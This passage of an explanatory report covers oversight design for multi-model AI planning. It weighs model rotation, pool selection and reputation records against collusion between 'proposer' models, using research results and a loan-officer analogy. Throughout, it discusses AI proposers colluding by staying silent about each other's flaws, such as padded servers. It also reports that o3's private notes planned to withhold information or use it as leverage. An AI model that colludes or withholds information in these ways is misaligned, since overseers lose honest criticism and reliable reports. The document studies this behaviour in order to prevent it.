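Researchers have long hoped that different models would compensate for one another's weaknesses. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) tested a system in which several models answer a question and another model merges their answers. Using only open models, the system outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions.

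*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit came from the variety of models. It compared six answers from six different models with six answers from the best of the six, merging each set in the same way. The merged answers from different models scored 59.1, those from the best model scored 65.7, and a single answer from the best model scored 53.1. Most of the benefit evidently came from having several answers to merge.

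Li and colleagues found that the proposers' quality and variety both helped, but quality helped more. Across three other tests, raising average quality by one standard deviation improved the result by 2.6 to 4.7 points, while the same increase in variety improved it by 1.4 to 2.8. In a test they built to favour mixing, with three specialist models and questions from all three fields, two mixtures beat repeated use of the best all-round model by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

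In a smaller experiment that is especially relevant to choosing a pool, they merged 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2 per cent when the second model was as good as the first, and fell by more than 1.5 per cent when it was about 5 per cent worse.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to mixing, reporting that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. But the study used small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its headline comparison measures a three-model mixture against the average single model rather than the best. A mixture can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one, so this result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues.

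Yang and colleagues also gained variety by giving agents different personas while keeping the models the same. On a set of science questions, four agents that voted were right 79.4 per cent of the time with the same persona and 85.7 per cent with different ones. A company with few good models could also vary its instructions, although two copies of a model with different personas should still count as one member of the pool.

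The most recent large test supports Li and colleagues. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested votes by every possible group of three from 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points, though Chen describes this result as supported in only one setting. He works for a company, and the study is a preprint.

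Models from different developers may add little variety. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved the score by at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a specially trained open model, whose answers resembled theirs less, raised the score by about 2.7 points. A company might therefore gain more by training one model differently than by buying another leading one.

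A larger pool also can't help with jobs that every model fails. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8 per cent. He also asked 79 science questions in two formats. All the models failed on the same 10 questions when they had to write their own answers, but on almost none when they could choose from a list. Migration plans are open-ended, so the company should expect both proposers to fail on some jobs, whichever two it draws.

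These studies mostly merged or counted answers, whereas the company asks its proposers to find flaws. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) is closer to that task, because its models had to spot malicious prompts. Only two of ten three-model combinations improved on their best pair, and every four-model combination did worse than its best three-model subset. But those combinations averaged the models' judgements, so a weak model could outweigh a correct warning. The company needs only one proposer to report a padded server, so even a weak critic can help if it notices what the others miss.

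The company can use this by having one of its best models write the plan and drawing a critic from the rest of the pool. The critic doesn't write a plan on that job, so the planner can't reward its silence by staying silent in turn unless they swap roles later. But the company no longer has two plans to choose between.

### Less practice at working together

Rotation could also disrupt honest cooperation, such as telling the other proposer which servers are already full. If models need to work together for a while before they share information well, changing the pair after every job will slow them down.

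Yadav and colleagues tested shorter and longer runs of their information game. The table gives the tasks each model's team completed as a share of what perfect play achieved in the same number of rounds.

| Model | 10 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 25% |
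| o3 | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 4% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came closer to perfect play in the longer game, and o3's results varied so much between runs that its improvement is uncertain. The other six models did not benefit from more time together by this measure. All eight models are now old, each result rests on about five runs, and a longer run of one game differs from a long working relationship over many jobs. Still, the results give the company little reason to keep pairs together for the sake of teamwork.

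The company can also improve teamwork in ways that don't depend on a shared history. When Yadav and colleagues told the agents to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit finished work at once, GPT-5-mini's team completed twice as many tasks. A small bonus for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output. Before the bonus, 39 per cent of o3's private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, even though withholding gained it nothing. If the company offers such a bonus, it should give it for sharing facts about the current system and never for agreeing with the other plan.

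### What a good record is worth

A consultant who keeps finding expensive mistakes can expect her client to hire her again. A proposer that gets a new label on every job can't build that kind of reputation with its partners, or with the manager if she sees only the labels. But an analyst can still use the log to recommend dropping the model coded M5 without knowing which model it is.

This takes a lot of data. By the formula in the company's test plan, distinguishing a model that succeeds on 90 per cent of jobs from one that succeeds on 70 per cent takes about 60 jobs per model. Distinguishing 90 per cent from 85 per cent takes about 700 per model. After 600 jobs in a pool of six models, each has worked on about 200, so the company can drop its weakest model with some confidence but can't rank its best ones.

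The company probably shouldn't try to match each job to the model most likely to do it well. Chen tested four ways of choosing a model from the wording of a question. Choosing perfectly would have raised accuracy from 92.3 to 96.7 per cent, but none of the four clearly beat using the best model every time. In one of them, GPT-5-mini made the choice, and it picked the same model for every question.

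Selection can also give the proposers a stake in the future again. If A knows that a good record brings it more work, it has a reason to care about jobs it will never remember. The effect on collusion depends on what the company counts as a good record. If each confirmed flaw that A reports is worth 2 extra points in later work, exposing B's padding earns A 6 points instead of 4, and the threshold for collusion between a fixed pair rises from one third to 0.6. But if the company counts plans that passed without objection, two silent proposers will have the best records in the pool. The safest measures are how many planted flaws a proposer catches and what costs appear after the job, because proposers can't improve either by staying silent about each other's flaws.

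Selection can also undo rotation, because a company that gives all its work to the two models with the best records has a fixed pair again. It should therefore set a minimum pool size, say four, and change the membership only on dates set in advance. It can make these changes without telling the proposers, which gives them no extra incentive but still improves the pool. The models' developers may still learn which versions the company drops and train the next ones to score well, so the choice of measure matters even if the proposers aren't told.

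### When banks moved their loan officers

Studies of bank staff show how rotation and personal records can work together. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) examines loan officers who managed a bank's relationships with companies and also rated those companies' risk. An officer who reported that a client was in trouble also cast doubt on her own work. When officers expected to hand over a client, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news.

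The working-paper version, *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2008), reports that the bank operated in Argentina and that its rules recommended moving each client to a new officer after three years. At the end of the second year, when a move was unlikely, companies with the best rating defaulted as often as those with the second-best, after allowing for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, their default rates differed by 28 percentage points.

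The same change appeared among clients who ended up keeping their officer, so the expectation of a move was enough to produce it. Computer-calculated ratings based on the same clients' documents showed no such pattern.

Officers had a strong reason to report a client's problems before their successors did. An officer who downgraded a client in the third year later managed 15 per cent fewer companies, but the damage to her career was two to four times greater if her successor exposed the problem. This incentive worked because the bank kept track of who had given each rating. A bank that hid its officers' names from its own managers would have lost the benefit. Similarly, the company should record which proposer missed a flaw that a fresh model later finds. The later check will influence a proposer's behaviour only if the proposer has information about it and has been trained to take the result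 into account.

Rotation had the opposite effect at a state-owned bank in India. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) examines one-year loans to farmers from officers who also moved after about three years. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 per cent more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18 per cent for the last three months and 22 per cent for the last month.

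The farmers kept no accounts and repaid everything at the end of the year, so a successor could find little evidence of careless lending. When a loan failed, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second had neglected to follow up. Loans also did worse if the officer had been due to leave but stayed, which suggests that officers took less care when they expected someone else to deal with the result. Rotation did help where the bank had firm evidence, as officers near the end of their terms were less likely to lend to people who had defaulted before.

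Clients might also suffer because a newcomer doesn't know them. Bhowal and colleagues compared borrowers who already had a relationship with their officer to those who did not, and found that rotation affected both groups equally. That is reassuring for a company whose proposers keep changing, although the officers could still consult each borrower's repayment history.

Rotating auditors involves a similar trade-off, since a new auditor has less to lose by reporting an old error but also knows less about the business. Hertzberg and colleagues note that France, Germany, Italy and the United States have required companies to change their audit partners, and that economists disagreed about whether this worked. A new partner from the same firm can still use the firm's files, and new proposers can similarly use the company's own description of its systems.

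The experience of the two banks suggests that the company should change proposers at points where it can check the work. If A designs a migration and C carries it out, each can blame the other for a failure. Responsibility is much clearer if A finishes a stage and the company tests it and logs the result before C takes over.

### Choosing which measures to use

The company should begin with the measures that barely reduce performance. It can make sure its rules can be followed, stop rewarding silence, and remove names and scores from what the proposers read. Rotation and resets reduce performance more, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent enough harm.

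Suppose a failed plan costs $20,000 to put right and unreported padding costs $2,000 per job. If the company acts on either plan at random, using a pool of all six models instead of the best two costs it 7.5 per cent of $20,000, or $1,500 per job. The larger pool must therefore prevent padding on at least three jobs in four to pay for itself. A pool of four costs $650 per job and must prevent padding on about one job in three. If silence also hid security flaws, raising its average cost to $10,000 per job, the six-model pool would need to prevent it on only 15 per cent of jobs. The case for a large pool depends on how much a hidden flaw costs compared with a weaker plan. High stakes alone don't justify one, because they may also raise the cost of a failed plan.

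| Situation | What to try first | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, separate jobs | Full resets, with a good description of the systems | Some repeated learning |
| Long jobs and several models of similar quality | Keep memory within a stage, then replace both proposers after testing the work | Knowledge lost at each handover |
| Long jobs and only two good models | Reset one proposer and let the other keep its memory | Half of the remembered knowledge |
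| One model much better than the rest | Let it plan, and rotate the critics | The choice between two plans |
| Silence continues with strangers and on a job known to be the last | Change the feedback or train the models | Engineering work, and access to a model's weights for training |
| A hidden flaw could do serious damage | The full design, with a person checking the plans | Weaker plans and staff time |

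If silence or easy approval earns points in a single round, the company should fix the feedback before introducing rotation. Rotating first would weaken the pool and still leave the criticism poor.

Training is the better choice when the work depends on long memory and a program can check whether a proposer followed the rule. Luo and colleagues trained a model that kept its full history. It still colluded little or not at all when they reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit, so the company may not have to retrain after every small change to its prompts.

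A company that rents its best models through an outside service could train one open model as a critic and pair it with a stronger rented planner. The company should first check that the critic finds enough planted flaws, because an honest critic that misses padding is as unhelpful as one that notices it and stays silent.
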